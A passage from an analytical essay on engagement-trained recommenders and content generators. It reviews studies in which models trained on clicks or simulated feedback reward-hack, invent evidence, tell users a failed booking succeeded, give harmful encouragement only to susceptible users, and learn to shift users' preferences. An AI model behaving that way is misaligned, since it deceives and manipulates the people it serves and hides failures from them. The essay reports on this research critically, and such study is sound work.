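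Making clickbait more expensive can lower the quality of recommended items while barely helping users. Creators won't spend more than the 1 point they could win, and if clickbait costs half as much as quality (γ = 0.5), they spend part of that budget on clickbait. In the example, the average quality of the recommended item falls from 0.67 to 0.14, while the user's average utility rises only from 0 to 0.08. Cheap AI tools would have the opposite effect, making items more polished but no more valuable to the user.

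The model has no fixed catalogue, so creators can make any combination of quality and clickbait, limited only by production costs, as the objection supposes. But the evidence that real creators behave this way is weak. The model predicts that quality and clickbait go together, and Immorlica and colleagues tested this on survey data from Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, using likes as a proxy for quality and the anger of the tweet's author as a proxy for clickbait. Angrier tweets did have more likes, but the rank correlation was only 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality, since people may like a tweet because it is angry.

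The model also assumes that users can judge an item before consuming it and will refuse anything that would make them worse off. In the model, competition can therefore destroy all the benefit of a feed but cannot make the feed harmful.

### How creators fit into the loop

The game happens all at once, whereas real creators need time to notice what works. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, treat the recommender, its users and its creators as one system with feedback, of the kind that engineers study when they design a thermostat or an autopilot. Each of the three has an internal state that changes over time. For a user,

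x(t + 1) = f(x(t), r(t))

y(t) = g(x(t), r(t))

where x is the user's state, such as their interests, r is what the recommender shows them, and y is what they do in response. Similar equations describe creators, whose responses include new items. Clicks and new items both flow back into the recommender and affect what it shows next.

In this loop, a recommender answers requests within seconds or minutes, but creators' decisions and users' opinions change over weeks or months. Creators move towards formats known to get high engagement, for instance because they are sensational or easy to share. They may also give up if too few people see their work.

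De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of 100 users, one group of 10, and three creators. One creator makes items that suit both large groups, another makes items that suit the small group, and the third makes items that nobody likes much. If the recommender shows each group its favourite items, the popular creator gets 95% of the audience and the niche creator gets 5%. In this example, creators tend to leave when their share falls below 10%, and one with 5% has only about a 0.5% chance of staying. Once the niche creator leaves, the value of the best item available to the small group drops from 0.9 to 0.2.

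Every recommendation in this example was the best one available at the time, yet together they drove out the only creator the small group liked. A platform can prevent this by guaranteeing creators some exposure in proportion to how relevant their work is, which keeps the niche creator without supporting the unpopular one. The paper is mainly about fairness, and its simulations are deliberately simple, so they illustrate the mechanism but can't be used to estimate the size of its effect on any real platform.

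The example strengthens the objection, since a ranking-only recommender can remove items from the catalogue as well as encourage new ones. Generation may have an advantage here, because a generator could go on making items for ten people when a human creator might get discouraged and stop.

### What holds creators back but not a generator

Both models make it plausible that creators adapt to the ranking. How far they go depends on what adapting costs them, how quickly they can do it and what they are willing to make. A platform with its own generator faces different limits:

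| Limit | Human creators | A platform's generator | What generation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per item | Hours or months of work | Computing time | Loosens the limit |
| Delay between feedback and the next item | Often weeks or months | Seconds to hours, plus training | Loosens it |
| Audience needed to repay the effort | Often thousands | Possibly one person for text, more for video | Loosens it, and nearly removes it for text |
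| Ability to refuse | Each creator decides | The company decides for every item | Removes individual refusal |
| Reputation and liability | A person's name is often at stake | The company's name is at stake | Removes the personal risk only |
| Diversity of aims | Money, art, politics, showing off and many more | Whatever the reward counts | Removes it within one generator |

TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week* reports that Inception Point AI, a podcast company with eight employees, makes each episode for about $1 and needs only 20 listeners per episode to make a profit. That implies it earns at least five cents per listener. Owens's *I'm looking for successful media entrepreneurs to feature in my newsletter* mentions a video podcast about the hospitality industry that costs $8,000 an episode, partly because its makers film on location. At five cents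 per listener, it would need 160,000 listeners per episode to cover that cost. This comparison overstates AI's cost advantage, because video costs more than audio. Inception Point's figures also call for caution, because Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive has suggested that some of it may have been a stunt.

Lower costs matter most for small audiences. Immorlica and colleagues show that when users differ widely in their tolerance of clickbait, a creator can realistically win only a small share of them and so invests little in quality. That investment approaches zero as the number of user types grows. A generator that can spread its costs over thousands of small audiences avoids this problem. Inception Point, for example, makes local pollen reports that no radio station would find worthwhile. But small audiences still don't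 justify content that is expensive to make, as Sora's losses showed.

The delay shrinks in a similar way. TheWrap describes software that scans the internet and suggests topics to Inception Point's staff, who can publish an episode within a day. Kuaishou's video agents and Meta's chatbot are faster still. But learning what works still takes time, because one person's response to one video contains very little information. A company has to collect many responses before it can tell what worked and retrain its generator.

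No amount of money or speed would make human creators comparable to a generator when it comes to refusing work. Creators in Immorlica and colleagues' game can decline to make an effort, but only to save costs. Real people also decline because they would be ashamed of the result. A platform that wanted a thousand false crime stories from human creators would have to find people willing to write them, and some of those it asked might tell a newspaper. With a generator, the few people who choose its reward and filters decide what it will make, and they can build in refusals. Inception Point avoids subjects that its models handle badly, and its staff check episodes on hard news before release, but most episodes go out without human review.

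None of Inception Point's more than 120 invented hosts can lose a career over a mistake. The company can still be embarrassed, as Meta was when a journalist asked about its invented articles. This reputational pressure depends on outsiders seeing the content. They can listen to a podcast, but they may never see an article that an app wrote for one reader.

Creators also want many things besides engagement. The $8,000 podcast earns very little directly. Its makers produce it to bring clients to their creative agency, so they have little reason to tailor it to the ranking algorithm. A generator is optimized for such other goals only if someone adds them to its reward.

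AI-generated content will not necessarily cover fewer topics. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models creators who can either pay to make an item that matches their own taste or get a free AI item on a random topic, with some topics more likely than others. Without intervention, most creators choose the free item, which leaves too much content on some topics and too little on others, and engagement falls across the platform. This result depends on the assumption that creators who use AI make no effort to steer it. Kuaishou steers its generator towards gaps in its stock of ads, which could make the topics more varied even though every ad is optimised for the same reward.

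### AI content that other people upload

In a third arrangement, already very common, someone makes a song or video with an AI tool and uploads it, and the platform's recommender treats it like any other item. This falls between a human creator and a platform's own generator. Production is as cheap and fast as the tool allows, but a person still chooses what to upload and why, and the platform does not train the tool on its users' responses.

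Such material can accumulate quickly, as it has in music. The streaming service Deezer received around 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *The flood of AI music is reshaping how streaming platforms handle new uploads*. The daily number had reached 75,000 by April 2026, and Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI* puts it at nearly 90,000 in June. Wendel (2026) gives the same figure in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, an October statement for Deezer, and says that on peak days these tracks make up more than half of what the service receives.

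Yet AI tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically because bots play the songs to collect royalties. If 85% are also fraudulent in 2026, genuine listening to AI music makes up about 0.15–0.45% of all streams. One man in North Carolina, who has pleaded guilty, collected more than $8 million by using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI songs, The Decoder reports. Deezer's head of research told Michigan Public (2025) that much of the uploaded material was essentially spam. His team had wondered whether the uploads came from a new musical scene or a change in young people's taste, but found neither.

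So half of the new music on a platform can come from AI with hardly any effect on what people hear. But Deezer's figures are weak evidence of what people would choose, because the company keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists. Listeners don't seem to reject the sound of AI music. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 97% could not tell two AI songs from a real one in a blind test, though 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter AI music out.

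Some short-video platforms recommend many AI-generated uploads to new users. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kapwing, a video-editing company, examined 10,742 TikTok videos and classed 59% of what new accounts saw as "AI slop", meaning low-quality, mass-produced AI material. On YouTube Shorts, Kapwing counted 104 such videos among the first 500 shown to a new account, or 21%, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube's AI Slop Problem And How Marketers Can Compete*. Kapwing also found 278 channels that published only AI slop and had 63 billion views in total.

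New accounts have no history, so these percentages don't describe what established users see. Views in a feed that plays automatically are weaker evidence of interest than a search for a song. Deezer and TikTok differ in more than their recommendation policies, since many people use a music service to hear songs they already know. Even so, the contrast suggests that what a platform recommends matters more than how much people upload. Search Engine Journal also points to a financial incentive, because YouTube pools the revenue from Shorts and divides it by views, which favours anyone who can make many videos for almost nothing.

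### How much of the objection survives?

The catalogue was never independent of the recommender, as the objection says. Where a format is cheap to produce and has a large audience, thousands of creators already look for whatever scores well, and more of them now use AI to do it. A platform that replaced them with its own generator would mostly speed up this process, which was producing clickbait before generators were introduced.

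The objection is much weaker for an item made to suit one person. Creators see totals, such as how many people watched a video and for how long, but only the platform can look up what a particular viewer clicked last night. A creator also could not earn a living from an audience of one. Human creators therefore had neither the data nor the financial incentive to write the false crime story set in the user's own street.

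## Does training a generator on audience response make it deceptive?

A platform's generator would have the data and the incentive to write that crime story. Whether training teaches it to do so depends on how people respond. If false items get more clicks than true ones, a generator trained on clicks may learn to write falsehoods that nobody asked for. "Deceptive" here describes text that misleads, regardless of why the model produces it.

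A direct test would train a generator on real users' responses and fact-check what it writes before and after training. Researchers have so far done only parts of this test. Some trained on real clicks without publishing a fact-check, and others checked for falsehoods but used AI models to simulate the audience.

### AdLlama, trained on real clicks

Meta offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their ads. The advertiser enters the ad's text, a language model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. The first models behind this tool were trained to imitate sample rewrites. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., July 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained to write ads that people click.

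The training needed a reward model, and the reward model needed examples in which only the text differed. Meta already had them. Advertisers had long tested several texts of their own for the same ad, with the same image, title and target audience. Jiang and colleagues turned these tests into about 7 million pairs and marked the text with the higher click rate as the winner. The reward model gives each text y a score r(y), and training adjusts the scores so that this formula predicts the winners as well as possible:

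P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A text that scores one point higher has a 73% chance.

The reward model picked the winner in only about 57% of new pairs, partly because click counts vary by chance. The researchers used texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times. At a click rate of 3%, 2,000 views bring about 60 clicks, give or take 8, so many pairs have no clear winner.

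Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make the ad writer maximise, on average,

r(y) − β · KL − α · length(y)

KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model, and Kuaishou's training also penalises this drift. KL is zero if both models give every text the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. The length penalty counters the model's tendency to write ever longer ads. The numbers β and α set the strength of the two penalties.

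Even with these penalties, the ads eventually became irrelevant or repetitive while the reward score kept rising, which is known as reward hacking. The researchers used a second reward model and a small number of human ratings to help choose a version from before the decline.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the best imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate (p = 0.0296), about 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. These advertisers also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, which suggests that they liked AdLlama's suggestions better.

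Jiang and colleagues report no measure of the ads' accuracy. They suggest studying creativity, tone and variety in later work, but not accuracy. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether AdLlama gained its clicks through clearer writing or bigger promises. Advertisers had to approve every text, and they know their own products and can get into legal trouble over false claims. But they also profit from exaggeration, so their approval is a weak guarantee of accuracy.

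AdLlama also differs from the kind of generator people worry about. It learned from responses to one batch of past ads written by people, never from responses to its own ads. Its reward model learned what works across thousands of viewers as a group, so it did not tailor text to individuals.

### Simulated customers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did look for falsehoods. They trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The models had instructions to stay faithful to the source.

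For each source, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, commented on the versions and each chose one. The simpler training method taught the model to imitate the version that the majority preferred. The other method, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* reports a 6.3% increase in sales, a 4.9% gain in vote share and a 7.5% engagement boost. El and Zou compared each trained model with its untrained version, and a model that had learned nothing would win half of these comparisons. The figures are percentage points above 50%, so the "7.5% engagement boost" means that one trained model won 57.5% of its comparisons before a simulated audience.

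To find misbehaviour, GPT-4o examined 1,024 texts per task from each version. The table gives the share of texts that it flagged before and after training with text feedback:

| What GPT-4o looked for | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign speeches | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
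| Populist language in campaign speeches | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Most of the rates rose, usually by a little. The best-known result, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose rate went from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's disinformation rate fell on the same task, although Llama also won more contests than before. Even after its increase, Qwen produced less disinformation than Llama did at any stage.

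The abstract also combines results from different models. It pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in elections with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. The social media figures, however, all come from the same model and training method.

GPT-4o flagged a text as disinformation only if it contained a number that was not in the source. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. A correct figure that was missing from the source would also count as disinformation, but an invented quotation without a number would not. The measure of misrepresentation is broader and closer to ordinary deception. One pitch, for example, described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material.

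El and Zou repeated the experiments with a different simulated audience. The first audience consisted of short biographies, and the two printed examples are film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The second specified only age, sex, education, income and urban or rural residence. With this second audience, populist language still rose by an average of 19% relative to the untrained models, and misrepresentation rose by 18%. Disinformation in speeches did not change on average. In posts, it rose in one of the four combinations of model and training method and fell in the other three. The increase in invented numbers therefore depends heavily on the simulated audience. The finding on misrepresentation is more robust, though it is based on a few dozen pitches.

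### Do simulated audiences respond like people?

El and Zou tested part of this question with human participants. They showed them pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one by the untrained Llama model and one by the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The 38 participants who passed attention checks preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its result with the simulated audience.

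El and Zou calculate a p-value of 0.00016 by treating all 925 choices as independent. But each person made about 24 of them, and each product came up about 19 times, so the true uncertainty is greater. More importantly, the check shows that the trained pitches were more appealing overall, not that the misleading ones were. Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches counted as misrepresentation, too few to account for much of the difference. El and Zou note that real users may know more than a simulated audience and punish invented facts.

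A later experiment gives reason to distrust simulated readers in general. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used an archive of headline tests from Upworthy, a website that showed visitors different headlines for the same article at random. Asked which of two headlines it would click, an 8-billion-parameter model chose the real winner 53.7% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. After training on the clicks, the same model was right 86.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, reached 72.1% without such training. (These pairs all had a statistically clear winner, which makes them easier than the pairs of ads at Meta.)

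The untrained model systematically favoured headlines phrased as questions, even though they reduced clicks. A generator trained with this model as its audience would learn to write questions and lose readers. It might learn to invent facts because GPT-4o-mini responds well to precise numbers, whether or not people do. A simulated audience could also understate the risk of deception, since people may fall for things that a language model does not.

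Jung and An found no method that predicted watch time much better than chance from text alone. Simulated audiences that only read text are therefore a particularly poor substitute for real viewers of video feeds.

### Do false claims persuade people?

It is easier to study whether deception helps a model achieve its goal when that goal is to change someone's mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* later that year) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each person discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. An AI system with web search then checked 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those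 of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

In one part of the study, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open Llama models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

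So selecting for influence on real people made the text slightly less accurate. A second method, training the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, instead raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points and had no significant effect on persuasion.

The loss of accuracy seems to come from the number of claims. The most persuasive conversations were full of facts and figures, and a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong. Instructing a 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information made it more persuasive but reduced the share of its claims that were accurate to 62%, from 78% with other instructions. With the combination of methods that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%,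 or about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

However, Hackenburg and colleagues found little evidence that the false claims themselves persuaded people. When they told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once they controlled for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product, which is encouraging because it suggests that a company could remove false claims without losing much influence.

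Tailoring the argument to the person also mattered less than many people expected. The researchers gave models information such as the participant's age, politics and reasons for their opinion, and in some cases trained them on it. This increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. The result is evidence against the assumption that an item becomes much more persuasive just because a system made it for one person. The effect could still be larger in a feed, because a platform has far more detailed records of what people do.

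The participants in this study had agreed to a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, whereas people scrolling through a feed can leave after a second. The study also found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model, so its results probably overstate how much a single generated article could change someone's opinions. Changing someone's opinion is also a different goal from getting them to click.

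### A prosecutor with nothing to add but inventions

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* that reinforcement learning for persuasion can greatly increase the number of false claims a model makes. Their experiment uses records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A language model plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. Another model plays a juror and states after each of three rounds how likely it is to convict. The prosecutor's reward is the change in this probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

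After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the prosecutor was far more convincing. With a stubborn juror, who started at 10%, one model's average gain rose from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more when talking buyers into viewing a house and when giving nutrition advice, though they had not been trained on either task.

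In these trials, unlike in the British experiments, false claims were associated with larger changes of belief. One possible reason is that the juror is a language model, which may be more credulous than a person. Another is that the prosecutor had only the list to work with, so it could offer the juror new information only by making it up, while the chatbots in Britain could draw on true facts about the world. If this second explanation is right, a generator is most likely to invent things when it has little true material, for example when it has to write a fifth exciting headline for a dull article.

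Wei and colleagues also tested whether the prosecutor model could recognise its own inventions, by asking it whether each of a set of invented claims from the trials was accurate. It often answered yes, and did so more often after training. Some of the falsehoods are therefore errors that the model cannot detect, and training rewarded them because they worked.

The researchers tried to fix this by training the prosecutor to spot fabricated evidence until it did so almost perfectly, but it still used nearly as many forbidden tactics as before.

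### Misleading only the people who fall for it

An average can hide a lot if a generator treats people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed this before most of the other experiments. They trained a small Llama chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users and found that it could learn to mislead them within a few rounds.

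In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error they could not see. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of going. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drugs and rewarded the chatbot for approving of it, so the chatbot learned to encourage them.

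The researchers then made the second setting more realistic by assuming that most users would reward good advice. Only 2% rewarded encouragement, and their profiles hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained chatbot gave these users harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice. Other differences between the profiles produced the same result, so it did not depend on the word "gullible" or anything like it.

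This behaviour is hard to detect. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two with susceptible users, and would have a 13% chance of containing none. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the chatbot before and after this training.

All of these users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance that some of them would reward harm. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find such people if they exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues that included a study with real people. In that work, training on human ratings taught models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right, which is a milder form of the same problem.

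A feed would make it easier to find susceptible users. The chatbot had only a short profile to work from, while a platform may have years of records showing which stories a person believed and shared. No published experiment has tested whether a generator with such records learns to deceive the most susceptible users.

### Can a company reward clicks without rewarding falsehood?

The simplest method is to lower the model's reward each time it breaks a rule. When Wei and colleagues did this for eleven forbidden tactics, such as false information and threats, the two prosecutor models used about 55% fewer of them. Their persuasiveness grew by only about a quarter. When persuasion was the only goal, it had grown by three quarters in one model and more than doubled in the other. The penalty reduced pressure more than falsehood. Results improved when the models first trained on honest arguments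 by a stronger model.

Models given a full description of the forbidden tactics behaved somewhat better at first, but instructions alone did not keep them from soon returning to those tactics as training went on. They sometimes listed the prohibited tactics in their written reasoning just before using them.

Filters can also lead a model to replace one harmful behaviour with another. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking example, this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. Adding ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up three quarters of the data.

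Headlines may be an easier case because they can be compared with the article. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes a method with one control for how engaging a headline is and another that suppresses clickbait. With both turned on, the headlines stayed closer to the article and were still livelier than the originals. The paper argues that clickbait is not an inevitable result of optimising for engagement, but it leaves tests with readers and real clicks to later work.

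Baidu, the Chinese search company, has tried something similar on actual readers. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, describe a system for a feed with more than 100 million daily users. A language model writes several headlines for an article, and a separate program chooses among them. For each headline, the language model's reward is

U = r_clicks + λ₁ · r_length + λ₂ · r_faithful + λ₃ · r_novelty

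The first term is the click rate predicted by a reward model trained on 8 million pairs of headlines. The faithfulness term is 1 if a checking model finds the headline safe and consistent with the facts, and a penalty otherwise. The novelty term rewards the model for moving away from the editor's wording, which makes the faithfulness check more necessary. A further bonus applies to the whole set and rewards headlines that differ from each other.

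In the live test, clicks rose by 2.57% and reading time by 0.87%. The rise in reading time is mildly reassuring, since readers who feel tricked by a headline tend to leave quickly. But a false headline can keep people reading, so reading time can't replace a count of false headlines.

Chen and colleagues call faithfulness a hard constraint, but in their formula it is one term in a sum, like accuracy in Kuaishou's MAPS, so other terms may outweigh it. The program that chooses among the headlines then learns from readers' clicks, so it will favour a misleading headline that gets past the first stage and attracts more readers than the honest ones.

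### The test that is missing

| Experiment | Who responded | What the system learned from | Published check on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Facebook users | Clicks | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Readers of a Baidu feed | Clicks and a faithfulness score | An automatic check during training |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 people in conversations | Changes of opinion | Yes |
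| El and Zou | Simulated audiences, then 38 people | Simulated choices | Yes, but not of what swayed the 38 people |
| Wei and colleagues | A simulated juror | Changes of belief | Yes |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Simulated ratings | Yes, as part of a check for harmful behaviour |

In simulations, training on audience response can produce deception, sometimes a great deal of it. Among the studies with real people, only the persuasion experiments measured accuracy as well as response, and they found that accuracy fell slightly. The two tests on live platforms showed that training on clicks brings more clicks. No published study compares how often a feed's generator misleads people before and after it learns from their engagement.

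Without such a comparison, false items in a feed can't show that this training makes a generator deceptive, because language models also produce falsehoods without the training. Meta's test feed included invented stories, though nothing indicates that the system learned from readers' taps. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examines 2,583 emails between AI models that competed in a simulated market, and classes 12.6% as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. The researchers had not set up the market to provoke misalignment.

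A company that runs a generator could make this comparison without much difficulty. It could give the same articles or products to the model from before engagement training and the one from after, then have people check the results for false claims. To reliably detect a rise in the share of false items from 2% to 3%, it would need about 3,800 items from each version. Kuaishou, whose reward for generated videos counts engagement but not truth, could do this with ads it has already made. A random sample would still miss deception aimed at a few susceptible users, so the company would have to check what those users see separately.

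## What else can change when items are made for one person?

Even if a generator tells people nothing false, it can change what they want, show them items that nobody else sees, and narrow its output as it learns from reactions to its own work. It can also make items people need that no catalogue contains. Researchers have studied preference shifts and feedback loops mainly in simulations, with systems that only choose among existing items. Those studies show how the effects arise, but not how strong they would be in a generated feed.

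### How a system can gain by changing what people want

A recommender trained only to get the next click gains nothing from changing a user's interests, because the change pays off later. This is different for a recommender trained on clicks over many sessions. If xₜ is the item at step t and uₜ stands for the user's preferences at that moment, it maximises

r(x₁, u₁) + r(x₂, u₂) + … + r(x_T, u_T)

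where each item also affects the preferences that follow:

uₜ₊₁ = f(uₜ, xₜ)

An item that earns little now can therefore be worth showing if it moves the user towards preferences that earn more later.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a small simulation in which recommendations change what users click. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One simulated user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. Posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. This rule is a crude version of an effect that some studies have found on social media.

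Suppose each right-wing post multiplies this user's chance of clicking left-wing posts by 1.1 (an invented figure). Thirty left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks on average. Six right-wing posts bring only 0.6 clicks, but they raise the chance of a click on each left-wing post to 0.4 × 1.1⁶, or about 71%. The remaining 24 posts then bring 17 clicks, for a total of 17.6.

The recommender found a strategy of this kind by trial and error. With left-wing users, it tested their tastes for roughly the first quarter of the session, showed them mainly right-wing posts in the second quarter, and then showed them mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave the centrist, whose tastes it could not shift, mostly centrist posts. A simple program that picked sources at random for ten posts, and then stayed with the most successful one, scored about as well. The polarising strategy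 was therefore hardly necessary, but the algorithm learned it each time the researchers retrained the system.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured what such a strategy costs the user. Their simulated users adapted their preferences to what they expected the system to show, and some preferences made their choices easier to predict. The researchers scored each recommender's choices by the users' preferences at the time, by the preferences they had started with, and by those they would have developed with random recommendations:

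| Preferences used for scoring | Trained for immediate engagement | Trained for long-term engagement | Long-term training with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Long-term training produced the most engagement, but its items would have been worth nothing to the same users at the start. The penalised version, whose reward weighted all three scores equally, produced less engagement but did far better on the other two scores.

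Training for immediate engagement also shifted preferences, though less. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives another reason why a short-term reward may not be enough to prevent such shifts. In its experiments, learners played a game in which cooperating lost them half a point in the current round but gained them a full point in the next. Learners trained only on the current round's reward should never cooperate, and ordinary ones almost never did. But when the researchers trained many learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst with copies of the best, many learned to cooperate.

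In a simulated news feed, the same selection among 20 recommenders made them predict clicks more accurately, and it made users' interests drift faster and further. Rotating the learners among different copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused, largely solved the problem in the game but not in the news feed. A company that tests many versions of a recommender and keeps those with the best monthly figures applies a similar selection, even if each version is trained only on the next click.

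All three simulations are limited because the researchers built in users whose preferences a feed can change. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which manipulation would be rewarded, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice. *SimUSER* (2025) reports that 50 simulated film viewers came to rate action and horror films higher after a recommender had shown them nothing else for more than 20 pages. But those viewers were language models, and the test was whether they would reproduce a known human tendency. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues on X did show that a feed can change real people's feelings, but the researchers chose how to alter the feed, and no algorithm had learned to do so for a reward.

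A change in preference is not always harmful. Brown describes how the BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending lesbian and bisexual stories and music to her. Brown distinguishes the desires people act on from the desires they want to have. By that standard, a feed can help someone as well as manipulate them, but clicks do not show which has happened.

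### From A to D

Some researchers design recommenders to shift people's preferences. *Influential Recommender System* (Zhu, Ge and colleagues, 2022) describes one that leads people towards an item they would not currently choose, such as a product that a company wants to promote. In the paper's example, a viewer has just seen *The Matrix*, and the target is the romance *The Notebook*. The system first recommends *The Abyss*, *The Terminator*, *Avatar* and *Titanic*, because other people's viewing histories connect these films.

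In tests on past data, the system's recommendations reached a randomly chosen film within 20 steps in 25.9% of cases, compared with 7.3% for the best alternative. For a randomly chosen item in a music catalogue, the system's rate was 14.2%. The tests involved no real users, and Zhu and colleagues assumed that people would accept every recommendation. They also note that simple methods of finding a path fail when too few items connect the start to the target.

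A generator could make the missing connections. Suppose that a user watches only videos about beekeeping, and a small political party pays for supporters. Suppose also that the user will watch a video only if it is at most 1 unit from their current interests, and that watching it moves their interests to that point:

| Item | Content | Distance from A | Exists already? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A beekeeping tutorial | 0 | Yes |
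| B | How a pesticide harms hives in the user's own town | 1 | No |
| C | Beekeepers in the town turn to the party for help | 2 | No |
| D | The party's general campaign video | 3 | Yes |

A recommender that only ranks existing videos can show D straight after A, but D is 3 units away and the user scrolls past it. Reordering the existing videos doesn't solve this. A generator can make B and then C, after which D is only 1 unit away. Large platforms already have intermediate videos for common routes, so generation matters most for routes that only a few people could take, like this one.

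*Leveraging LLMs for Influence Path Planning in Proactive Recommendation* (2024) comes close to this by having a language model write the whole path. Its instructions must restrict the model to films from before 2001 because the test catalogue contains only those. A system that could generate the items itself would not need this restriction.

Nobody has shown a live system leading users from A to D with items it made for the purpose. Kuaishou's published reward scores one video at a time, so a video gets no credit for a benefit that appears only several steps later. *Proactive Recommendation in Social Networks* (2024) warns that planned sequences can fail when users stray from them, particularly if the target is far from their interests. A generator could make a new step from wherever the user went, but it would have to guess correctly many times in a row. In the British experiments on persuasion,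 knowing more about a person made messages only slightly more persuasive.

Generating content may weaken one reason for a platform to shift its users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them. A platform with few good beekeeping videos gains by turning a beekeeper into a football fan, but it gains less if it can make beekeeping videos on demand. It would still gain from making people more predictable or more valuable to advertisers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) predicts the latter, although it argues for personalised models, and calls it "preference laundering".

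### Items that nobody else sees

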